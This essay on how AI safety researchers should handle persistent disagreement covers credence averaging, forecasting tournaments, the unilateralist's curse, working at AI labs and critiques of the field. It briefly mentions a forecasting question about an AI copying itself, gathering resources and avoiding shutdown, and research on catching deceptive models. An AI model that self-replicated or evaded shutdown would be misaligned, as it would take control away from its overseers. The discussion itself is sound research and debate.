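If a researcher and her colleague make unrelated errors, and one of them typically makes errors twice as large as the other's, she should still average their judgements unless she is at least 92% sure which of them is the better judge. Averaging cancels less error when people share errors, as members of the AI safety community probably do. She would still have to be 75% sure to choose one judgement over the average, and people who disagree about labs seldom have track records that would justify that much confidence.

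Results about dates don't automatically carry over to credences. A lab is either net positive or it isn't, so the truth is 1 or 0, and two credences can never fall on opposite sides of it, as two guesses at a date can. Averaging credences helps only because squared error penalizes confident mistakes severely. Squared error is still a reasonable way to score credences, since adding up the distances from the truth would reward people for rounding every opinion to 0 or 1. The best test is therefore to score people's probabilities directly.

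Another option, between trusting one expert and averaging everybody, is to average a small group. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) reports four studies in which averaging a small part of a panel did at least as well as averaging the whole panel under a wide range of conditions. People liked the idea, although they are generally reluctant to average and would rather follow an expert. A researcher who doesn't want to poll the whole field could ask a handful of colleagues, as long as she doesn't choose the ones who agree with her.

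### Four months of persuasion

In most of these experiments, people saw a number without any argument for it. Researchers who disagree about AI can discuss their arguments, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has tested whether this brings their views closer.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest in which 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and 89 experts forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They first worked alone, then discussed their forecasts with people from their own group, and later argued with the other group in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

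Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months neither AI experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other's forecasts. The median AI expert ended with a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

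They would find this puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians, but not if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will be able to embarrass them by showing they were wrong. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This evidence is limited, because someone who expects AI to become lethal only when it is far more capable would make the same forecasts without any bias. The believers also overestimated how worried other people would be, which is harder to explain without bias.

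### Eight weeks of looking for a crux

Some readers thought the tournament had failed to bring people's views closer because the superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for AI risk. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

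The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and each person had a video call with someone from the other side every fortnight. The sceptics also read Karnofsky's essays on AI and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

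They were forecasting an existential catastrophe, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of the public and political reaction to GPT-4, which had just come out. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. So there is little sign that the discussion itself changed anyone's forecast much.

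How far each side moved depends on the scale. In percentage points, the worried group's median moved 20% of the way towards the sceptics' starting point, while the sceptics' median moved less than 0.1% of the way towards the worried group's. On a log-odds scale, which treats a change from 0.1% to 0.2% as about as large as one from 25% to 40%, the worried group moved 5% of the way and the sceptics 3%. Both log-odds figures are far below the 27% that Yaniv's students moved towards a stranger's guess about the Suez Canal.

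Averaging would have required much more, though how much depends on the formula. The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.8%.

### Which explanations failed

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap and found moderate evidence against the first, that the two sides hadn't engaged with or understood each other. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. However, the sceptics' summary of the worried group's case omitted that group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. Some participants also said that the other side had misunderstood them.

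The second explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should have been able to name events that would bring their views closer. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

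No single question could do much better, because a person's current credence has to equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% could still move to 1% or above, but she can't think there is more than a 10% chance of it, because that alone would put her current credence above 0.1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found more support for the other two explanations, which concern the long run and people's general outlook. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including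 a halving of the population and very low well-being, the median probability was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried group. Much of the dispute was therefore about when disasters would happen and how severe they would be.

The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, so some participants may have been waiting for one another.

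One reader of that summary took it as evidence against the worried group. He wrote that if a long argument fails to move a set of clever people with good predictive records, that is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. He added that AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds. However, most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions settled within two years. The tournament now provides a partial test of how well that skill applies to AI.

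### Scoring the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes are known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
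| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Someone who began with equal trust in the two groups could use these figures to compare them. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because one underlying surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains them all. The combined evidence in the experts' favour is therefore perhaps closer to a single ratio of 2 or 4 to 1 than to the 65 to 1 that multiplying the ratios would give, and it concerns only how fast AI improves.

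The experts had no such advantage overall. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

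Views on the dangers of the coming century also didn't differ noticeably between the quarter of participants who were most accurate on short-range questions and the quarter who were least accurate. A researcher therefore can't use these accuracy scores to decide which camp to believe about extinction. The scores are still relevant to one part of the disagreement, because sceptics whose case relied on slow progress have now seen AI advance faster than they thought likely.

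The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats five out of six. These were real forecasts about an uncertain future, so the result is better evidence for pooling credences than any experiment about dates. But the medians did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, and because both groups underestimated AI, no way of pooling their forecasts could have produced the right answer.

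### Why sign is harder to score

None of these studies had people judge whether safety work does more good than harm. The questions were about when things happened, how fast AI would improve and how likely it was to cause disaster. People who agree on all of these can still take opposite sides over Anthropic, as Carlsmith and many of its critics do. Field's survey came a little closer, with a question about whether safety work wastes time.

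A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad is easy to score because an AI either reaches the gold-medal standard or doesn't. Judging whether a lab has helped or harmed is harder because it requires a comparison with a world without that lab, which nobody will ever see. Suppose a supporter thinks that Anthropic has lowered the chance of catastrophe from 22% to 20%, while a critic thinks it has raised it from 18% to 20%. Both now put the chance at 20%, so whether a catastrophe happens by 2100 would not be evidence for one view over the other.

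Repetition doesn't help much here, because there are only a few frontier labs and each affects what the others do. Forecasters, by contrast, can answer dozens of questions and build up a record. Yaniv paid his students a bonus for accurate judgements, but an experimenter couldn't do the same for researchers judging labs, because there are no answers to check their judgements against.

An anonymous survey of safety researchers could show how their opinions divide if it specified the work, baseline and time span and asked separately about harm and no effect. It would still measure only what they believe.

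Researchers can score some of the smaller predictions behind their verdicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researchers at 0.8 and 0.2 are waiting to see whether rival companies copy a lab's new safety rule within a year. The researcher at 0.8 thinks this is 80% likely, and would move to 0.85 if it happened and 0.60 if it didn't. The researcher at 0.2 thinks it is 25% likely, and would move to 0.50 or 0.10. The gap between them, now 0.60, would fall to 0.35 if the rivals copied the rule and to 0.50 if they didn't. They can expect more from such a question than the sceptics could because neither of them is close to certain.

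If the rivals adopted the rule, he could still say that they would have done so anyway, under pressure from customers or governments. To answer him, she would need evidence about their reasons, such as internal documents or accounts from people involved in the decision.

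## What should a researcher do when colleagues remain divided?

The researcher and her colleague may argue for months, check each other's smaller predictions and still disagree widely. Suppose she accepts the case for giving both views equal weight and moves to a credence of 0.5 that her project is net positive. That credence alone doesn't determine whether she should continue the project.

Suppose a researcher's credence that her project helps is 0.8, her colleague's is 0.2, and she moves to 0.5 because of the disagreement. If the project is worth +10 if it helps and −4 if it harms, its expected value is now 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = +3, so she should continue. If it is worth +4 if it helps and −10 if it harms, the expected value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so she should stop. In general, a project that would gain *G* or lose *L* is worth doing when the credence that it helps is above *L*/(*G*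 + *L*), which is 0.29 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. At 0.8 she would have gone ahead in both cases, and her colleague at 0.2 would have refused in both, so moving to 0.5 changes her decision only in the second.

People who disagree about whether a project helps or harms should also compare how large they expect its effects to be. One may think the worst outcome is a few wasted years, while the other expects that a failed project would speed up the race between AI companies. The researcher also has to consider what else she could do, since even a helpful project is a poor use of a year that could go to a more valuable one.

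### Working on an idea one doubts

Lewis, who defends modesty, suspects that many people can't keep working on an idea while admitting that it is probably wrong. Fleisher argues in *Rational Endorsement* that researchers don't need to believe the theories they favour. He describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies a moth with brightly coloured wings. Her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous. Ellie also thinks this explanation is more likely, but she takes up a newer idea, that the moths signal to one another, because hardly anyone is working on it. She defends it in print and plans her experiments around it, but outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

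Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement. Someone who endorses a theory argues for it, reasons from it in her research and sticks with it through much contrary evidence, because she wants the field as a whole to find the truth. She can endorse a theory she thinks is probably false, but not one she knows is false. Endorsement applies only within a field of research, so Ellie needn't rely on the signalling theory when she invests her savings.

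Fleisher's main argument is about how a field should divide its work. If one theory is 80% likely and its rival 20%, researchers who each choose the likelier theory will all work on it, and nobody will be prepared if it is wrong. Suppose a field has ten researchers, exactly one theory is true, and each person working on the true theory has an independent 30% chance of establishing it. If all ten choose the likelier theory, the field has a 78% chance of success. If three of them switch to the rival, the chance rises to 87%. The first to switch lowers the field's chance of establishing the likelier theory by about one percentage point and raises its chance of establishing the rival by six.

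Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* supports a similar conclusion with the example of a team of five who must answer a yes-or-no logic problem by majority vote. Vi is right 90% of the time and each of the others 75%, independently. Vi votes first, for "no". The next player has worked out that the answer is "yes". Given Vi's record, he should think there is only a 25% chance that "yes" is correct, but he should still vote for it, because the team will be right about 93% of the time if they all vote for their own answers and 90% if everyone copies Vi. Barnett concludes that a philosopher's views should be the ones that seem right to her when she sets aside how many colleagues agree, which is close to reporting an own-lights credence.

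Researchers who argue for theories they doubt may mislead people. In *Against Publishing Without Belief*, Basu (2024) compares academics with journalists, who are also under pressure to publish, and connects that pressure with the spread of misinformation. Fleisher replies in *A Defense of Endorsement* that endorsement can be sincere because it doesn't deceive anyone. That seems right when the audience knows that researchers sometimes defend theories they doubt, and other researchers usually know this. But a politician or an investor probably doesn't know it when a safety researcher says that her method will catch deceptive AIs.

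According to *Problems with publishing philosophical claims we don't believe*, Fleisher also allows researchers to publish claims they don't believe if the claims are meant to promote debate, but not if they are meant to add to the evidence. An interpretability researcher may therefore argue that her approach is the most promising one even if she privately puts the probability of that at 0.3, but she may not report that it caught a deceptive model unless she believes it did.

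### Patients who get the other drug

Barnett tests his view on a case where other people could suffer. Fifty doctors treat and research the same illness, and no patient can safely take both available drugs. Forty-five doctors think drug X works better, while Holly and four others favour drug Y. When these doctors have disagreed in the past, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Barnett thinks Holly should give her patients X but may still choose Y for her research, because the field learns more if a few people study the less popular drug.

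In some AI safety work, a researcher can spend her own time on an unpopular theory of how networks represent facts and still advise a company to use the safety test that most experts trust.

But AI research itself can harm people who had no say in it. If critics are right that an agenda makes AI systems more powerful, everyone is exposed to the result, including people who have never heard of the agenda. It is as if studying Y in the laboratory changed every patient's treatment.

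Endorsement doesn't help a researcher who doubts whether her method does more good than harm. She can endorse the claim that the method will work while thinking it unlikely, because a failed method mostly wastes her own time and her funder's money. But a harmful method may hurt other people, and the benefit to inquiry doesn't justify that risk to them. Fleisher accepts that moral reasons override the reasons for endorsing a theory.

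### The most optimistic of five

Often any one of several people could launch a project without asking the others. In 1859, Australia had hardly any wild rabbits, and many people could have introduced them. Thomas Austin, a grazier, thought that a few "could do little harm" and had a dozen or two sent from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to explain why well-meaning people launch too many harmful projects. Each person estimates a project's value and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Some estimates are too high and some too low, but only the highest one matters, because one person can launch the project alone. Buyers at auctions have a similar problem, since the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

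Suppose a project's true value is −0.5 and each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person working alone will wrongly go ahead 31% of the time. If any one of five people can launch the project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. The table also shows how often each way of deciding would stop a good project worth +0.5.

| Who decides | Bad project goes ahead | Good project doesn't |
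|---|---|---|
| One person | 31% | 31% |
| Any one of five | 84% | 0.3% |
| Majority vote of five | 17% | 17% |
| The average of five estimates | 13% | 13% |

The average does slightly better than the vote because it accounts for how good or bad each person thinks the project is. Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. If all five people's errors were half as large, at least one would still go ahead with the bad project 58% of the time.

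The calculation assumes that people make unrelated errors, which is doubtful for AI safety researchers. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five people goes ahead falls to nearly two thirds, which weakens the curse. But averaging their estimates also helps less, because the average is wrong 26% of the time instead of 13%.

The curse reverses when any one person can block a project, because the most pessimistic person then decides whether it goes ahead. A joint pause in AI development has this weakness. If five companies agree to stop and any one can ruin the agreement by carrying on, the pause will last only as long as the company least in favor of it complies.

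### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to follow it.

The simplest option is for everyone to share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. But people often still disagree afterwards, as the sceptics and the worried forecasters did after eight weeks. Sharing can also be dangerous in itself, for example when scientists are deciding whether to publish a recipe for a virus.

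People can also correct their own estimates even without talking to one another. Each asks what the project is probably worth if she is the only one who wants to launch it. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the values of possible projects vary around zero about as much as people's errors do, and everyone follows the same rule. With four people, each should launch only if her own estimate is above about 1. For a project worth −0.5, this cuts the chance that anyone launches it from 77% to 24%.

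The third way changes what people do but not what they believe. Bostrom and colleagues summarise it as "comply in action, defy in thought". People can follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or act only if they think a vote would go their way. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to this until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce the chance of launching the bad project from 84% back to 31%.

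The third option, leaving the decision to a group, suits the two researchers who put the chance that the project would help at 0.8 and 0.2, because neither has to accept that the other is right. The more optimistic researcher can keep arguing that the project would help while leaving the decision to a group that includes her colleague.

### Who gets a vote

It isn't obvious who should belong to the group. Bostrom and colleagues start with the people who can launch the project, since they are usually easy to identify. But some others could have gained that ability and never tried because they thought the project was a bad idea. Leaving them out tilts the vote towards going ahead.

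A vote among the heads of the leading AI labs on whether to train a more powerful model would exclude everyone who decided years ago that nobody should build one. It would also exclude nearly everyone who might die if the model were dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues mention competence and being affected as possible grounds for letting more people vote, but leave the question open.

They also consider someone who wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. It might be unfair to let him influence people who are prepared to give way when he isn't. Even so, the others' restraint still helps. In the example with a project worth −0.5, if four of the five respect a majority vote and the fifth ignores it, the chance that the project goes ahead is 37%. That is much worse than the 17% when all five respect the vote, but far better than the 84% when each acts on their own judgement.

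The calculation changes if the fifth person is certain to go ahead. The others can't stop the project by holding back, so the only question is whether it would be better for someone more careful to launch it. Karnofsky wants careful companies at the frontier for this reason, and his argument depends on his being right about their rivals.

### The case for acting alone

Many people now admire past dissidents and whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most others who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admit it isn't clear that the world would be better if people had always followed their principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission.

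Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest. They add that other pressures may have held people back so strongly that the curse only brought them closer to the right amount of boldness. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) similarly suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as the principle requires. If so, consciously trying to conform would make them too cautious.

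In the table, a majority vote prevents many bad projects but also stops 17% of good ones, which almost always go ahead when anyone can launch them. If every project is worth either +0.5 or −0.5, letting anyone act beats voting once good projects are about four times as common as bad ones. Good scientific ideas may well have been that common, but it doesn't follow that the same is true of building superintelligence, where one mistake could outweigh any number of successes. The historical record also can't include a disaster that left nobody to record it.

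Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch the dangers. It is also good that entrepreneurs pursue ideas most people consider worthless, because a market economy depends on such innovators. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where there are small chances of enormous harm, weak regulation or new technology, and he says future AI involves all three. Some AI companies have since adopted safety policies and invited outside evaluators, but a company can still rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in 2026.

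Another objection is that the curse isn't inevitable. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* criticises people who talk as though the curse affects anyone who acts alone. Someone who has already lowered her estimate to allow for it may reasonably go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational people could do this, but doubt that real people can do the calculation. A researcher who says she has allowed for the curse should at least be able to say how many other people could have launched the project and why they didn't.

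### Why a field needs people who differ

Researchers who agree too early can abandon a better method. Suppose an established method is known to work 50% of the time, and a new one works 55% of the time, but nobody knows the new one's success rate. Two teams each try the new method ten times. If they pool their results and give up when it has worked fewer than ten times out of twenty, they will wrongly abandon it 25% of the time. If each team sees only its own results and gives up after fewer than five successes, both will abandon it only 7% of the time.

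The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied this effect in computer models. His simulated scientists choose repeatedly between two methods and learn from their own results and their neighbours'. When they see fewer of one another's results, they take longer to settle on a method but more often settle on the better one. Zollman calls this temporary, useful disagreement transient diversity. If the scientists are both poorly connected and very stubborn, the disagreement lasts too long and does harm.

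Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor questioned how general the result is. They ran similar models with other settings and found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, such as when there were few scientists, small trials and little difference between the methods. AI safety arguably resembles the hard cases, since it has few researchers and weak evidence about which agenda works. But nobody has fitted such a model to the field, so these models give only a weak reason to tolerate unpopular agendas.

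The example of the two teams also shows why the argument doesn't apply to dangerous projects. If the new method really works only 45% of the time, the chance that at least one team continues with it is 41% when they pool their results and 75% when they don't. Keeping results separate makes it less likely that both teams drop a good idea because of bad luck, but it also makes it more likely that one of them continues with a bad idea. In most research that wastes some time and money, but if the bad idea is a dangerous AI system, one team that continues is enough to cause a disaster.

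Deference can also make a whole group less accurate while making each member more accurate. Suppose ten people have estimates with unrelated errors, each with an expected squared error of 1. The average of the ten has an expected squared error of 0.1. Then nine of them move halfway towards the tenth, who is well known but no more accurate than anyone else. Each of the nine improves from 1 to 0.5. But the tenth person's error is now part of every estimate, so the expected squared error of the group's average rises to 0.325, about the same as averaging three independent estimates.

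A funder who wants to know what the field thinks should ask people for probability estimates based on their own judgment, before they discuss the question, and defer to the combined estimate only when making a decision. This keeps the disagreement useful without letting the most confident person decide how the money is spent.

### Working for a company that may do harm

A career decision combines these problems, because an employee contributes both her own research and some support for everything else the company does. Carlsmith says whether Anthropic is net positive is "not a decisive crux" for whether he should work there, provided his own work would do good. He knows people concerned with AI safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative, and he thinks they are right to be there.

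He accepts a presumption against it. To a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so if the institution is harmful, she should expect to be harmful too. He thinks her particular work can outweigh this, but that she has to look at each case and allow for bias.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company with 1,000 employees does 100 units of net harm. A new safety researcher adds 0.1 units of harm by strengthening the company, but her research does 0.3 units of good. Her net effect is +0.2, even though her employer makes the world worse. She should still turn the job down if she could do 0.25 units of good elsewhere. Carlsmith expects that if he leaves Anthropic, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere.

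But everyone at the company can make this argument. If the employees' effects add up to −100 and each thinks her own is positive, many of them must be wrong. The people who accept such jobs are also those with the highest estimates of how much good they would do, just as the highest bidder wins an auction. One reader of Carlsmith's post shared a review that mainly criticized him for saying too little about how safety researchers might all talk themselves into the same justification.

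As precautions, Carlsmith plans to keep in touch with people who hold other views, and to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or his shares lost their value. He would treat being unable to write freely as a strong reason to leave. He doesn't want to rule out moving closer to his colleagues' views, since he might learn something from them. That is reasonable, but he can't easily tell whether he is learning from them or just conforming. A stronger precaution would be to write down in advance which company actions would make him resign, and give the list to a friend who opposes the company.

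Carlsmith grants that a job could do good on balance and still be wrong to take, for example if no one may help impose a serious risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it. He has a fairly strong intuition that some people at AI companies are acting rightly, but he doesn't try to settle the matter. Lougheed (2020), in *Introduction to the Epistemology of Disagreement*, reports that Matheson takes a stricter view, that people should be cautious and refrain when an action is controversial.

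Matheson's advice works best when everyone agrees that refraining is not wrong. A researcher can usually refuse a job at a lab without wronging anybody, so if she thinks there is a 50% chance that taking it is permissible and she has a good alternative, the cautious choice is the alternative. The advice is less helpful to someone who thinks her absence would leave a dangerous model untested.

### Trying less hard

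Some people also conclude that when it is unclear whether a project helps or harms, those working on it should avoid pushing themselves too hard. They argue that the harder people strive for a goal, the more they bend the evidence to justify it, and the less able they are to step back and notice that they are doing harm. This concern is separate from the usual one about burnout, and it matters much more for someone trying to improve the far future than for someone distributing bed nets, who can be fairly sure that the immediate effect is good.

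An example with invented numbers shows when the argument holds. A researcher plans to spend ten years on a project that is equally likely to do one unit of good every year or one unit of harm every year. If it is harmful, she has a probability *q* of noticing after two years and stopping; otherwise she continues to the end. Her expected effect is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × (2*q* + 10(1 − *q*)), which simplifies to 4*q*, so the project has positive expected value only if she has some chance of noticing the harm and stopping.

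With ordinary effort and *q* = 0.6, she can expect to do 2.4 units of good. Suppose that working harder makes her effects, good or bad, 50% larger, but also makes her less likely to notice harm. Her expected effect is then 6*q*, so the extra effort helps only if *q* stays above 0.4. If *q* falls to 0.2, she can expect to do half as much good as she would with ordinary effort.

Nobody knows how far hard work lowers *q* for safety researchers. In a more speculative version of the argument, the brain treats both wants and beliefs as expectations about the world, so wanting an outcome automatically distorts one's view of it. One reply is that wants and beliefs are easy to tell apart, because people want what isn't yet the case and believe what they think already is. The practical argument relies only on the familiar observation that people who have given up a great deal for a project are reluctant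 to hear that it was a mistake.

The argument need not conflict with Fleisher's view that researchers should stay committed in the face of difficult evidence, because a researcher can be stubborn about whether her method will work and still respond quickly to signs that it is doing harm. She could also keep her long hours and still protect *q* by asking a critic to review the project every year and promising in advance to take the result seriously.

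### Which choices need agreement?

The case for requiring agreement is strongest when a choice can't be undone and other people would bear the harm. The bet at the start of this section, +4 against −10 at even odds, had an expected value of −3. If people could detect the harm early and stop it after a tenth of the damage, the loss would be 1 instead of 10, and the expected value would be 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = +1.5. A reversible project can therefore be worth trying while people still disagree about whether it helps or harms. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse doesn't disappear when a mistake can be undone, since undoing it takes resources and people may not notice the damage in time.

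Who bears the harm matters because a person may take risks with her own career that she may not take with other people's lives. The table applies both tests to some typical decisions.

| Choice | Can it be undone? | Who bears most of the harm? | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agenda to work on | Yes, at the cost of some years | The researcher and her funder | The researcher |
| Whether to argue publicly for an unpopular view | Mostly | The researcher | The researcher |
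| Whether to join a lab | Yes, except for work already done | Everyone, but only slightly | The researcher, after talking to people who would refuse |
| Whether to publish a method that could speed up AI | No | Everyone | A group that includes people outside the project |
| Whether to release a model that might be dangerous for anyone to download | No | Everyone | A public body that answers to the people at risk |
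| Whether to break a joint pause | Hardly | Everyone | All the parties to the pause |

For the last three, a researcher's own credence shouldn't settle the matter, even if it is 0.8. If there is no suitable group, she can follow Bostrom and colleagues' advice to act only if she thinks a majority would approve. She would do better to ask a few of the people most likely to object, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

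People will sometimes disagree about which row a choice belongs in. Someone who thinks that every interesting result eventually leaks will say that choosing an interpretability agenda already amounts to publishing it, and so should need wider agreement. Before starting, the researcher can partly address this worry by settling with a critic which kinds of results she will show to outsiders before publishing. Neither of them will know yet what she will find, so neither can tailor the rule to a particular result.

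## What follows if critics judge the whole field harmful?

Some critics think AI safety as a whole does more harm than good. A researcher whose agenda is criticized can switch to another agenda, but that won't help if the whole field is harmful.

These critics give nearly opposite reasons. Some say safety work has sped up dangerous AI or made it look acceptable. Others say it delays useful technology, distracts people from more urgent problems, or gives too much power to a few.

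*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) lists eight possible harms drawn from both camps. Schmied started from Karnofsky's remark that the odds are close to 50+ε%, and found that nobody had written a good list of what could go wrong. He puts the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", and says it wouldn't take much to change his mind. He also thinks people in the field often sound overconfident, which may make them too eager to act.

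### Speeding up AI and making it look safe

Schmied's list ends with capability externalities. Critics usually raise these against a single agenda, such as RLHF or interpretability, but he points out that a field can also speed up AI by training people, raising money and telling the world how powerful AI will be.

*When is AI safety research harmful* explains how safety work could lead companies to release dangerous systems. Safety research makes AI do more of what people want, and companies are more likely to deploy AI that is more useful. If making AI safe is very hard, some systems that seem safe when they are deployed won't be. The argument is weaker if failures come in degrees, because a slightly safer system does slightly less damage, so all safety research helps.

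Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, makes the narrower claim that technical safety researchers should expect to do harm by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. He thinks they can't catch up with the engineers, who keep enlarging the models and connecting them to more outside systems. (If each connection can be on or off, adding one doubles the number of possible combinations.) He also argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help turn them into products, and that a report about a dangerous ability may inspire a colleague to build it. He adds that commercial pressure can change what researchers are paid to do, and that a serious-looking safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

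Most of this depends on the claim that safety research can't catch up. If researchers could make the systems safe, slightly faster development and some good publicity for the labs might be acceptable. One objection to the claim is that engineers don't check every possible combination of states in an aeroplane either. Remmelt answers that other industries make machines safe by first deciding narrowly what each machine is for, who will use it and where. He thinks lab leaders refuse to do this because they want everyone to use their systems everywhere. He would welcome safety staff who worked on narrowing the uses, so even he does not object to all safety work at the labs.

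Geoffrey Miller, replying to Schmied, thought safety-washing was the most serious item on the list. He wrote that companies such as Anthropic recruit naive young people from effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible, for "safety work" that amounts to little more than virtue-signalling. Ren and colleagues showed how a company could pass off ordinary progress as safety progress, but they did not show that company safety teams spend most of their time doing this.

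A reader of the LessWrong copy of *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* added a more immediate risk. Security software often has deep access to the computers it protects, and it has long given attackers new ways in. Tools for monitoring and restraining AI could have the same weakness.

### Delaying benefits, distracting people and concentrating power

Jamie Harris told Schmied that AI might be very useful and its risks might be small or easy to overcome. In that case, safety work would have delayed the benefits, or even prevented them if a temporary pause became a permanent ban. It would also have drawn talent and money away from better uses. Schmied replied that a delay hardly matters to someone who cares mainly about the far future, and that a permanent ban is unlikely because groups that want growth eventually win out. Harris accepted that these harms look smaller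 from a purely longtermist perspective, but said they could still be significant.

Someone who thinks the danger from AI is real can reject the complaint about delay without being a longtermist. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and safety work postpones this by a year, so that 6 million more people die. Lowering the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by 0.075 percentage points would save as many lives on average. The median superforecaster in the persuasion tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, so safety work would have to remove about a fifth of that risk to make up for the delay. The median AI expert gave 3%, and safety work would have to remove only a fortieth of that. People who expect AI to save many more lives, or who think it is less likely to cause extinction, could reasonably conclude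 that the delay does more harm than the safety work prevents.

Another commenter, titotal, worried that so many people who study threats to humanity focus on AI safety that other, more pressing threats could be neglected. The commenter also feared that warnings of doom could drive someone to violence, and that people in the field might pass on their utilitarian beliefs and habits of reasoning to future AIs. Schmied found these points interesting but probably didn't see them as major worries.

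Critics outside the field emphasize politics more. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that treating superintelligence as destiny places it above questions such as democratic governance. As evidence, the nonprofit cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, OpenAI's grants for aligning superhuman systems, and a British alignment programme backed by governments and investors. This funding reflects what the funders care about, but it doesn't show that they would otherwise have spent the money on democratic governance. If they would have spent it on something unrelated, the field has taken nothing from that cause.

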